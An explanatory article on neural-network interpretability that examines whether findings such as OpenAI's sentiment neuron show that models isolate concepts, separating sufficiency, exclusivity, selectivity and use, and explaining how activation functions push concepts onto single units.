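# Do single-neuron findings overstate how cleanly models isolate concepts?

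## What does it mean for a model to isolate a concept?

A neural network turns each input, such as a product review, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what the network has learned. They have long reported cases in which one number in a list tracks an idea that a person would recognize, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks, whether a photograph shows a table lamp, or whether a review is favourable. Readers can easily take these reports as proof that the network keeps the idea separate from everything else it represents. Some also conclude that a handful of labelled examples would be enough to extract the idea from the network and use it.

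Both conclusions depend on what "keeping apart", or isolating, means. The word covers several claims, and a finding about one number can support some of them without settling the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across different contexts. A concept may match an everyday category such as "dog" or "words of praise", but it need not have a name in any human language.

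### Units, directions and probes

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers at one place in a network for one input. Each number is the value of one *unit*, also known as a neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, give the example of BERT, a language model whose base version has 768 units in each layer's output. Many studies of transformers, the design behind most current language models, look at the *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

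A *direction* is a weighted combination of units. To read it, one multiplies each unit's value by its weight and adds up the results, an operation known as the dot product:

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h is the activation vector, w is the weight vector and d is the number of units. A single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

Researchers usually look for a direction with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from w · h plus a constant. They collect activation vectors for labelled inputs and train only the probe's weights to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged. The weights they find depend partly on the penalty used in training. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to zero and so favours a few specialized units. An L2 penalty, on the squared weights, tends to spread the weight over groups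 of units, as Sajjad and colleagues explain. So if a probe relies on three units, those units are enough to predict the concept, but the network may also represent it elsewhere.

### A concept on the diagonal

Take a layer with only two units, and reviews that differ in two respects. Sentiment, s, is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Formality, t, is a whole number from −10 (very casual) to +10 (very formal), with all values equally common and unrelated to sentiment. Suppose that training has produced these two units:

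unit 1 = s + t  
unit 2 = s − t

A favourable review with a formality of 4 gives the activation vector (5, −3), and an unfavourable review with a formality of 6 gives (5, −7), so unit 1 has the same value for both. Across all reviews, the best possible rule for predicting sentiment from unit 1 alone is correct about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and unit 2 does no better. But the sum of the two units is 2s, which is +2 for every favourable review and −2 for every unfavourable one. The layer therefore represents sentiment along the diagonal, the direction with equal weights on both units. Someone who inspected the layer one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that it holds almost nothing about sentiment.

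Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

new unit 1 = (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2 = √2 · s  
new unit 2 = (unit 2 − unit 1) / √2 = −√2 · t

The first new unit is a perfect sentiment unit, and the second is a perfect formality unit. The rotation preserves every length and angle, and reversing it recovers the old values exactly, so the layer holds the same information as before.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied the same manoeuvre to a real network, using a layer of 256 units from a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognize places. A unit counted as a detector for a visual concept if the image regions that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with regions people had labelled with that concept. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation need not change how the network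 classifies images, because the rest of the network can first undo it. If the rest of the original network computes g(h) from the layer's activations h, and the rotation Q turns h into r = Qh, then g(Qᵀr) gives the same output.

Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reached the opposite view of units in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the images that most excited a single unit with those that most excited a random combination of units, found both sets equally coherent, and inferred that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But they judged coherence by looking at only the top few images. Bau and colleagues used a more demanding test, scoring every unit against labelled concepts over a whole data set. In the network they rotated, the original units clearly matched concepts better than combinations of units did.

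### Four claims in one word

Suppose a researcher announces that a unit isolates sentiment. The announcement could mean any of the following, and each calls for a different test.

| Property | Claim about the unit or direction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | It alone predicts the concept | Train a probe on it and nothing else |
| Exclusive | Nothing else predicts the concept | Remove it and train a probe on what remains |
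| Selective | It responds to nothing else | Vary other concepts and watch its value |
| Used | The model's output depends on it | Remove it or fix its value, and watch the output |

Invented cases show that each property can hold when the other three fail. For *sufficient*, suppose a unit equals 2s + f, where s is sentiment as before and f is +1 for formal wording and −1 for casual. Its possible values are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and its sign always gives the sentiment. The other three properties can still fail, because the unit also responds to formality, another unit may hold an exact copy of its value, and later layers may give both units a weight of zero.

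Suppose a network detects sentiment only through the word "superb", and only one unit responds to that word. That unit is *exclusive* because no other unit carries information about sentiment, but it misses every favourable review that lacks the word. It may also respond to "Tuesday", and later layers may not use its output.

Real networks seldom represent a concept in only one place. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to tell from BERT's activation vectors whether a word begins a phrase. They then deleted the directions it had found, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the more common answer. They had to delete 36 directions to erase this one yes-or-no property. Sajjad and colleagues report work that classed 85% of the neurons in pretrained language models as redundant.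 Barez and colleagues note that even a direction that makes a language model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, may be one of several structures behind refusal.

A unit that fires only for favourable reviews is perfectly *selective* for them, even if it fires for just 5 in every 100. The network may still represent sentiment elsewhere, and it may not use this unit at all. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is not selective, and researchers call it *polysemantic*. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

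Suppose the sum of a hundred units decides a model's star rating, and each unit matches the true sentiment 60% of the time but also shifts with formality. Setting any one unit to zero changes some close ratings, so the output depends on that unit and it counts as *used*, even though it predicts sentiment poorly, is one of a hundred such units, and responds to more than sentiment.

Probing cannot test this last property, because a probe is a separate classifier from the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this disconnect among the method's main limitations. In the experiment on BERT, the probe for phrase beginnings was right 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting all 36 directions left BERT's accuracy at predicting words essentially unchanged, moving it from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the directions for broad parts of speech, such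 as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Those figures come from text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting the phrase-beginning directions lowered accuracy by a little under one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the part of the model they tested.

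High selectivity is also a poor guide to how much a network relies on a unit. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored units in image classifiers from 0 (equally active for every class of image) to 1 (active for only one class). They then silenced units one at a time (*ablation*). In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from losing it was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs, it was −0.43. Ablating single units understates their role when other units can take over their function, but that redundancy is itself a failure of exclusivity.

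Three of the four properties have close relatives in research on *disentanglement*, the study of representations that separate the factors behind the data. Eastwood and Williams formalized three criteria in 2018. As *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) words them, disentanglement means that each variable captures at most one factor, completeness means that a single variable captures each factor, and informativeness is the amount of information the representation holds about the factors. These correspond roughly to selective, exclusive and sufficient. "Used" has no counterpart, because none of the criteria concerns what a network does with the information. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds that measured informativeness depends on the capacity of the predictor. The same is true of sufficiency, since a more flexible probe may find a concept that a linear probe cannot.

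### Placement and labels

Two more questions are easy to confuse with these four. One is whether a concept is *axis-aligned*, meaning that its direction is a single unit, or nearly so. In the two-unit example, the diagonal is sufficient for sentiment, selective, and exclusive in the sense that removing it leaves only formality. All of this was true before the rotation, which changed only the alignment with an axis.

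Whether we should expect concepts to align with units depends on the layer. A layer has a *privileged basis* if the architecture or the training process treats its coordinates differently from other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that a privileged basis encourages concepts to align with units but does not guarantee it. A privileged unit can also represent more than one concept. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ask whether a unit carries more information about a target than a random direction would, and a unit can pass that test while mixing several concepts.

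The number of labels a learner needs to find a concept's direction depends on what else varies in the data and on the learning method, as well as on where the concept sits. In the rotated layer, sentiment has its own unit. If a learner is trained on only two labelled reviews, a favourable one with a formality of 8 and an unfavourable one with a formality of −8, both the sentiment unit and the formality unit separate the pair, but the gap in formality is eight times as wide. A learner that maximises the gap will put most of its weight on formality and will then classify a casual, favourable review as unfavourable, even though sentiment is perfectly isolated and axis-aligned. More varied labelled reviews would correct this error.

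### The two inferences

People usually infer from single-neuron findings that if one unit tracks a concept, the model isolates that concept, and that a few labels will therefore elicit it. *Elicitation* means getting a model to apply a concept it has already learned. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post about a model trained on Amazon reviews, is the best-known source for both inferences. It reported a unit containing "almost all of the sentiment signal" and a classifier that needed 11 labelled examples to match an earlier system trained on 6,920.

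If a single unit predicts a concept's labels with high accuracy, that unit is sufficient for predicting them. The result also shows that the concept has an axis-aligned direction, provided the labels single out that direction and not another that happens to fit them. It does not test whether only that unit encodes the concept (exclusivity), whether the unit encodes only that concept (selectivity), or whether the model uses the unit.

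The premise matters because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves, with labels that are scarce or partly wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hope that if a strong model already represents the concept, a weak supervisor only needs to elicit it rather than teach it.

John Wentworth had made a bolder version of the argument in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. He observed that concepts such as "tree" turn up in networks as a single neuron or a simple direction, and gave about a 70% chance that human values would have a similarly simple form, though probably not one as simple as a single neuron. A learner trained on poor data about what people want might then use that existing concept. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the learner to model the flawed process that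 produced the labels. Wentworth doubted that there must be a level of data quality that meets both conditions, and put the chance of the approach working in the short term at about 10%.

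## What did the sentiment neuron experiments show?

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the sentiment neuron while trying to learn a useful representation of text without labels, work they describe in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They chose sentiment as the test case. Earlier sentence encoders trained on novels had done worse than supervised systems on tasks such as judging product reviews. The three researchers suspected that the mismatch in subject matter was partly to blame, so they trained their model on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text. Knowing whether a reviewer liked the product probably helps a good deal in predicting the rest of the review, which they offer as one possible reason the model learned sentiment so well.

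### A month of training and eleven labels

The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. An LSTM keeps part of that state in memory cells, each holding one number that can persist over many steps. The multiplicative variant lets the latest input change how the network carries its state forward. Radford and colleagues used a single layer of 4,096 units and trained it to predict the next byte, which in English text is the next character. One pass over the reviews took a month on four graphics processors and used no sentiment labels.

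To build a classifier, the researchers ran each labelled text through the trained model and kept only the values of the 4,096 cells after the last byte, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic classifier, a linear probe that outputs a probability, on these values. They used an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labels were scarce.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, this classifier correctly classified 91.8% of sentences as favourable or unfavourable. The previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. On a version of the task with finer grades of sentiment, the new classifier scored 52.9%, just below the record of 53.6%, and the authors found this result confusing.

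The famous 11-label result comes from this experiment. With 11 labels, the classifier's average performance over 100 runs matched that of an earlier convolutional network. OpenAI added that 232 labels were enough to match the 30-model ensemble. In both cases the classifier could use all 4,096 units.

Results were weaker on Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. With the full training set the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that uses counts of words and short phrases. The early plateau is what one would expect if the labels only had to identify something the model already computed. It also shows the limit of this approach, since more labels cannot add what the model does not represent. Radford and colleagues suspected that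 a model trained on product reviews represented little about hospitality, location or atmosphere, and that, because it processed text byte by byte, its representation of a long review mostly reflected the last few sentences. They also pointed out that a linear classifier on fixed features must eventually stop improving.

### One unit against 4,096

While fitting the L1 classifier, the team noticed that it used surprisingly few units, one of which stood out. When they plotted this unit's final values for IMDB film reviews, they saw two humps, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units, so the unit alone made about 8% more errors.

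The model learned the sentiment unit without labels, but the researchers found it by looking at the weights of classifiers they had trained on labelled reviews. They needed the labels because nothing inside the network marks which of its 4,096 units tracks sentiment. The 11-label result does not mean that 11 labels would have been enough to identify the unit. If all 4,096 units sorted reviews at random, each would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting 11 reviews all right. It would have the same chance of getting them all wrong, which is just as good for a classifier that can reverse the sign. On average, four units would therefore look like perfect sentiment detectors by luck.

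From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, Radford and colleagues inferred that a single number held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. This does not follow. Let S be the sentiment label, A the value of the unit and B the values of the other 4,095. Information theory divides the information that the whole vector carries about S into two parts:

I(S; A, B) = I(S; A) + I(S; B | A)

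The first term is the information the sentiment unit carries by itself. The second is what the other units add once that unit's value is known. A small gap in accuracy suggests that the second term is small, but it leaves open how much the other units carry by themselves, which is I(S; B). Suppose one of them were an exact copy of the sentiment unit and the rest added nothing to it. The second term would be zero, yet B would predict sentiment as well as A. To find out how much the other units carry, one has to remove the sentiment unit and test how well they predict sentiment without it.

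### Writing with the unit held fixed

A model that predicts the next byte can generate text by sampling a byte from its predictions, feeding that byte back in as input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step. With the unit at +1, the model produced praise for trousers and hammocks. At −1, it produced complaints about blank packages and broken goods, although some of these reviews also contained a positive sentence, such as "Great little item." The researchers thought these positive sentences might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

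This experiment changes the unit while the model is running, and the text changes with it, which shows that the model uses the unit. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only about ten printed samples and the authors did not count how often the tone changed. Holding the unit at an extreme value also shows only that it can set the tone, not that the model depends on it in ordinary operation. One could test that by fixing the unit at a neutral value while the model reads real reviews and measuring how much worse it predicts the next byte.

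### Replications

In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA (2018) trained the same kind of model on the same reviews in about four hours instead of a month, using up to 128 graphics processors. Their 4,096-unit models scored between 90.1% and 91.2% on the Treebank and between 90.4% and 92.7% on IMDB, close to the original. When a badly chosen learning rate spoiled the language model, sentiment accuracy also suffered, falling as low as 65.4% on the Treebank. This supports the idea that the model learns sentiment because sentiment helps it predict text. But Puri and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole vector, so their paper replicates the classifier but does not test the single unit separately.

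In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own model and again found one unit with a far larger classifier weight than the others. Its sign was reversed, so high values meant an unfavourable review, and they report the same reversal in NVIDIA's reproduction. João Carvalho, a master's student at the University of Freiburg, also found a reversed unit in *concept neurons*, after training an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the reviews. All units together classified 84.8% of Treebank sentences correctly, and unit 981 alone classified 80%.

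The reversed sign is arbitrary. An LSTM computes exactly the same outputs if one flips the signs of a cell's value, the weights that write new content into the cell and the weights that read from it, so training does not favour either sign. The sign does matter to someone who wants to use the unit. Even if they already knew which cell to look at, they would need at least one labelled review to learn which end of the scale was favourable.

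In a bachelor's thesis from the same university, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) examined, among other questions, how much training data a model needs before such a unit appears. She trained models on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million reviews. No sentiment unit developed with 0.2 million, and accuracy improved as the data grew. She then tried the same method on other concepts. The results were mixed for spam in emails, and no useful unit emerged for the mood of song lyrics. In preliminary runs with a different implementation, classifying lyrics as happy or sad was 61% accurate with the best unit and 62% accurate with all units together. An earlier system had reached 72.5% on lyrics. Here, too, one unit did nearly as well as the full vector, but only because the full vector did so poorly, so a small gap between the two means little unless accuracy is high.

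Carvalho then looked for grammatical concepts in a second LSTM, which he had trained on Wikipedia. He found a standout unit for verbs but none for adverbs or the spaces between words, although a classifier using three units identified the spaces with 97.8% accuracy. When he labelled each byte with a part of speech, he got 53% right using the best unit for each category, 62% using three units per category, and 87% using all units. Sentiment in reviews therefore looks like an unusually favourable case, and the original authors had picked the review corpus for its closeness to the task.

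### Do selective units matter more than others?

By the time these replications appeared, researchers working on image classifiers had begun to question the attention paid to such units. Morcos and colleagues named the sentiment neuron among the selective units that others had highlighted, and objected that nobody had tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance. In their networks it hardly did. To score a unit, they compared its average activity for the class that excited it most, μ_max, with its average activity across all other classes, μ_−max:

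selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

A unit with a little information about every class scores low on this measure. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which gives such units credit, and got much the same result. In a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, silencing highly selective units did no more damage than silencing unselective ones. In their smaller photograph classifiers, the negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and they found no relationship in later layers.

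Experiments also suggest that heavy reliance on single units is associated with poor generalization. As more units were silenced, networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the same photographs, the five that generalized best withstood the loss of units better than the five that generalized worst.

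*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) showed that overall accuracy hides much of the damage from removing a unit, because the loss mainly hurts a few classes. Units mattered more for those classes than directions obtained by randomly rotating the layer, but had only a small advantage for overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites work in which gains on other classes made up for such losses. It also argues that silencing a unit in a trained network can show whether that network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place.

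Little of this transfers directly to the sentiment neuron. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, which are what an image classifier must output, and they said their results might not hold for units that respond to other features. Sentiment is such a feature, because a language model never outputs it and can only use it to help predict the next byte. The practice of testing what happens when a unit is removed did carry over.

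### Taking the unit away

Donnelly and Roegiest investigated that question using the original model, whose weights Radford's team had released. For each of four data sets, they trained one classifier on all 4,096 values, one on all but the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Input to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
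|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

The bottom row shows that the unit is largely *sufficient* for telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The unit comes closest to the full vector on IMDB, the data set behind the original claim, where the gap is 0.82 percentage points. On the other three sets the gap is at least 3 points, and on the Treebank the unit alone makes 39% more errors than the full vector.

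OpenAI's classifier, trained on 232 Treebank labels, matched the 90.2% accuracy of an ensemble. The sentiment unit alone reaches only 88.52%, even with a threshold set using the whole training set. The classifier must therefore have already been using other units at 232 labels.

The middle row shows that the unit is not *exclusive*. Deleting it lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and the other 4,095 units together do better than the sentiment unit alone on all four data sets. On the Treebank, accuracy rises by 0.11 points without it. Donnelly and Roegiest take this as a sign that the unit can hurt accuracy, but the rise amounts to about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,800, which is too few to support that reading.

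They then asked how many of the remaining units it takes to replace the sentiment unit. They trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times on the Treebank, with a new random set each time. Most of the random sets beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution of their scores. Only about one in 41 random sets would include the sentiment unit, so its presence cannot explain their success. Some other units also came close to the sentiment unit when used alone, though many predicted sentiment poorly.

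A hundred ordinary units can together beat one exceptional unit because their mistakes partly cancel out. If each of 100 units gave the right answer 60% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. Mistakes in a real network are correlated, so the gain is smaller, but combining units still helps. Random sets can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't have dozens more sentiment neurons, because much of the vector carries weak information about sentiment and a classifier with enough labels can combine it.

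### What else moves the unit?

Of the four properties, these experiments tested selectivity the least. The two humps in the IMDB histogram show that the unit's value changes with sentiment, but not what else changes it. Finding that out would require holding sentiment constant and measuring the unit's value while varying the product, the length of the review, the formality of the language or the position in the text. None of the experiments on the sentiment unit did this systematically.

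Donnelly and Roegiest tested the effect of position by adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than chance. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. Adding one "Wonderful" to them lowered accuracy by only about a point, to 91.16%, but adding ten sentiment words lowered it to 50.30%.

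The collapse occurred in the classifier that reads all 4,096 final values. They did not report a figure for the sentiment unit alone, but it has by far the largest weight in that classifier and presumably shares the weakness. The problem almost disappeared when they averaged each cell's value over the whole text rather than using only the last value. Accuracy on the Treebank was then 88.03% without the extra word "Wonderful" and 89.13% with it. So the earlier values did reflect the unfavourable words, but the final state gave too much weight to the end of the text.

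Radford and colleagues coloured the text of several reviews according to the unit's value at each character, and described the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. OpenAI noted that it jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and also makes large adjustments at the end of phrases and sentences. A running estimate of tone is different from a verdict on the whole review, but the two nearly always agree in an ordinary short review, so labels from such reviews can't show which one a classifier has found. Adding "Wonderful" separates the two, and shows that the classifier relied heavily on the tone of the last words.

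Even on unaltered text, some errors suggest that the unit responds mainly to surface wording. The unit that Carvalho found classed "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like old-fashioned swashbuckling" as unfavourable, perhaps because of the word "nothing". Donnelly and Roegiest found that 30% to 40% of the misclassified examples were the same whether they used the unit's final or average value. Those they inspected by hand expressed sentiment indirectly, for instance through a list of comparisons to famous writers and film-makers.

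### Deleting a feature is not deleting a unit

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input and left it in place in the language model. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining values, so it could use sentiment information from any other unit. Its success shows that the information is redundant, but not which copy the model uses when it predicts the next byte. The table therefore doesn't show that the neuron hardly matters to the model.

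Because the network is recurrent, each cell's new value depends on the outputs of all the cells at the previous step. The sentiment unit can therefore affect the other cells hundreds of times over the course of a review. The experimenters deleted only the unit's final value, so some of the sentiment information in the other 4,095 values may have come from that unit. Testing what the network can do without the unit would require holding it at zero while the network processes the review, then training a classifier on the remaining cells.

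*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes experiments on subject-verb agreement, which requires a model to remember whether the subject was singular or plural until the verb arrives. The researchers set each unit of a trained LSTM to zero in turn, without retraining, and tested whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. They found individual units for singular and for plural, and how much silencing one of them hurt agreement depended on whether the subject was singular or plural. This shows directly that the model depends on these units, because no new classifier was trained that could compensate for the silenced one.

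The results also vary from one trained network to the next. In the English network just described, removing one unit could reduce agreement accuracy to chance. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeated the procedure on more models trained with the same settings and found no single unit with as large an effect. But in 20 Italian models tested on grammatical gender, silencing three of 1,300 units reduced average performance to near chance when the sentence contained a noun of the other gender.

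More recent work suggests that a small number of neurons can still have a large effect in a modern transformer. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), the researchers silenced the neurons most closely linked to an emotion and measured how far the model's activation vectors still pointed in that emotion's direction. Silencing two to four neurons per layer lowered this score sharply, and silencing up to 128 per layer had little further effect. However, two to four neurons per layer add up to many across the whole model, and the score measures the model's internal state, not the text it writes.

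For the sentiment neuron, the only evidence of this kind is the text that Radford's team generated with the unit held at +1 or −1. That text shows that the unit influences the output. No one has measured how much worse the model would perform without it, and the redundancy in the table suggests that other units could partly compensate.

### The untested case of few labels

The second limit of the critique is that Donnelly and Roegiest trained all their classifiers on full training sets, which for the Treebank means nearly 7,000 labelled sentences. With that many examples, a classifier can learn suitable weights for a hundred weak predictors, or for 4,095 of them. With 11 examples, it cannot reliably estimate even a hundred weights, whereas the sentiment unit needs only a threshold and a sign. Their comparison therefore shows that the unit is dispensable when labels are plentiful, which is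 when a single convenient unit is least useful.

The original few-label result does not fill this gap. Radford and colleagues trained their classifier on the whole vector with an L1 penalty, a method that helps when most units are irrelevant. The penalty probably steered the classifier towards the sentiment unit, but they did not report which units it used when it had only 11 labels, or compare its accuracy with that of a classifier without access to that unit.

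Neither team reports repeating the 11-label experiment with the sentiment unit deleted, which would be a direct test. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean that so few labels were enough because sentiment was concentrated in one unit. If accuracy barely changed, the explanation would have to be the representation as a whole.

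## How does a network's architecture push concepts onto single neurons?

Sentiment settled on one unit partly because most of the functions between the network's weights act on each unit separately. The unit's accuracy does not explain this, and the training objective offers no obvious reason for it. A model could predict the next byte equally well if sentiment were stored along a direction that combines several units, as long as the weights that read the state pointed along that direction.

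### Functions that act on one unit at a time

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes each result through a fixed function, called the activation function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrix step has no preferred axes, because if the input is rotated, the matrix can be adjusted to compensate. ReLU can't be adjusted this way. For example, it leaves the vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) unchanged because neither contains a negative number. After the 45-degree rotation used earlier, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0), and ReLU turns both into (0.71, 0), so the difference between them is lost to later layers.

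Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of coordinates can pass through an activation function without loss. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B satisfying

φ(Ax) = Bφ(x) for all x

where φ applies the function to each unit. If the layer has no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies, including every rotation. With ReLU, the only ones left are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. With the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that LSTMs use for their gates, only reorderings remain. With tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, one can reorder units and flip their signs. So the function singles out a set of axes but does not determine which axis a concept will occupy. This fits the replications of the sentiment neuron,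 where the sign of the unit varied from model to model.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the result on a five-layer classifier of small photographs. They transformed the values just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

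*Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends this reasoning to pairs of networks. Suppose the values in adjacent layers of two networks match up to a linear map and a constant shift. If the task is hard enough and both networks make real use of their activation functions, in senses the paper defines, then their individual units must also match, apart from order and scale. In trained networks, the units match only partly. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another trained from different random starting weights. When they allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of units at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most of the layers they tried. A general linear map still did better, which suggests that some of what one network represents with a single unit is spread over several in the other.

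### Memory cells and forget gates

The LSTM behind the sentiment neuron has a further unit-by-unit step, which it repeats for every byte of text. It updates its memory cells by the rule

c_t = f_t * c_(t−1) + i_t * u_t

Here c_t is the list of cell values after step t, u_t is the candidate new content, and the asterisk means multiplying each unit by its own gate. Gates take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each old value is kept, and the input gate i_t sets how much new content is added.

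Suppose a model stores a concept equally in two cells, at (1, 1), and adds nothing to them for three steps. If the forget gates stay at 0.9 and 0.5, the values shrink to 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.5³ = 0.125. This turns the concept's direction from 45 degrees to about 10. A concept stored at (1, 0) becomes (0.729, 0), which is weaker but points the same way.

This turning does harm when the same two units hold a second concept. In the earlier example, unit 1 was s + t and unit 2 was s − t, with s for sentiment and t for formality, so their sum was 2s. After three steps with gates of 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is 0.854s + 0.604t. Its sign follows sentiment reliably only when formality is −1, 0 or 1, and a classifier that adds the two units is right for about 57% of reviews instead of all of them. Different weights could correct for these gates, but gates depend on the text and change from step to step,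 so no fixed weights would work for every review. If each concept had its own unit, the sign of the sentiment unit would stay correct for any gates above zero.

An LSTM can also keep a diagonal intact. If both forget gates are equal at every step, the two values shrink by the same factor and the direction does not change. Training can produce equal gates because the network computes them from learned weights, but the two cells can then no longer forget separately. Suppose a model tracks both sentiment and whether the text is inside quotation marks. When a quotation ends, the model should clear the second and keep the first. If each concept has its own cell, the model can do this by setting one forget gate near zero. If the concepts lie on the two diagonals of a shared pair of cells, no setting of the forget gates erases one and preserves the other, so the model would have to write new content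 that exactly cancels the old. The architecture therefore favours aligning concepts with single cells but does not force it.

How much this explains the sentiment neuron is uncertain, because Radford's team did not report that cell's gate values. If its forget gate and those of many other cells stayed close to 1, a sentiment signal spread across those cells would have survived nearly as well as one stored in a single cell.

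### Moving the axes

If unit-by-unit functions cause the alignment, then moving the axes on which a function acts should move the representations too. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. The ordinary tanh function, written for a whole vector, is

f(x) = Σ tanh(x · e_i) e_i

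where e_i is the axis of unit i. Bird replaced these axes with a rotated set, b_i:

f(x) = Σ tanh(x · b_i) b_i

The version in the experiments is slightly more general, since it also allows more or fewer axes than units.

Bird measured where the activation vectors lay by sweeping a cone around the plane between each pair of axes and recording the share of vectors inside it. In a network with 24 units trained on handwritten digits, this share rose and fell in step with the rotated axes, which it did not do before training. At its peak, the cone contained the vectors for around 90% of the test images in some planes but almost none in many others, so the vectors had gathered around only some of the available axes. Bird repeated the sweep on a ten-unit network with the ordinary unit axes, which gave one small peak, and with random axes, which gave none. Inspecting that network unit by unit would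 have missed most of its structure.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special axes altogether. The replacement function shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. The two kinds of tanh give the same result for a vector on a unit's axis but differ elsewhere. For example, the vector (2, 0.5) lies 14 degrees from the first axis. Ordinary tanh maps it to (0.96, 0.46), at 26 degrees, whereas the rotation-symmetric version maps it to (0.94, 0.23), which is still at 14 degrees.

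Bird trained five networks of each kind for every design, mostly with 18 to 32 units per layer, on digits or small photographs. With ordinary tanh, the activation vectors usually gathered into narrow beams along the axes or midway between them. With the symmetric version, they mostly spread out smoothly. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, showed the same contrast. Bird chose everything else in the networks to avoid favouring the unit axes. He used plain gradient descent with momentum and drew the starting weights from a distribution with no preferred direction. The networks reconstructed images rather than classifying them, because giving each class its own output unit would also have favoured the axes.

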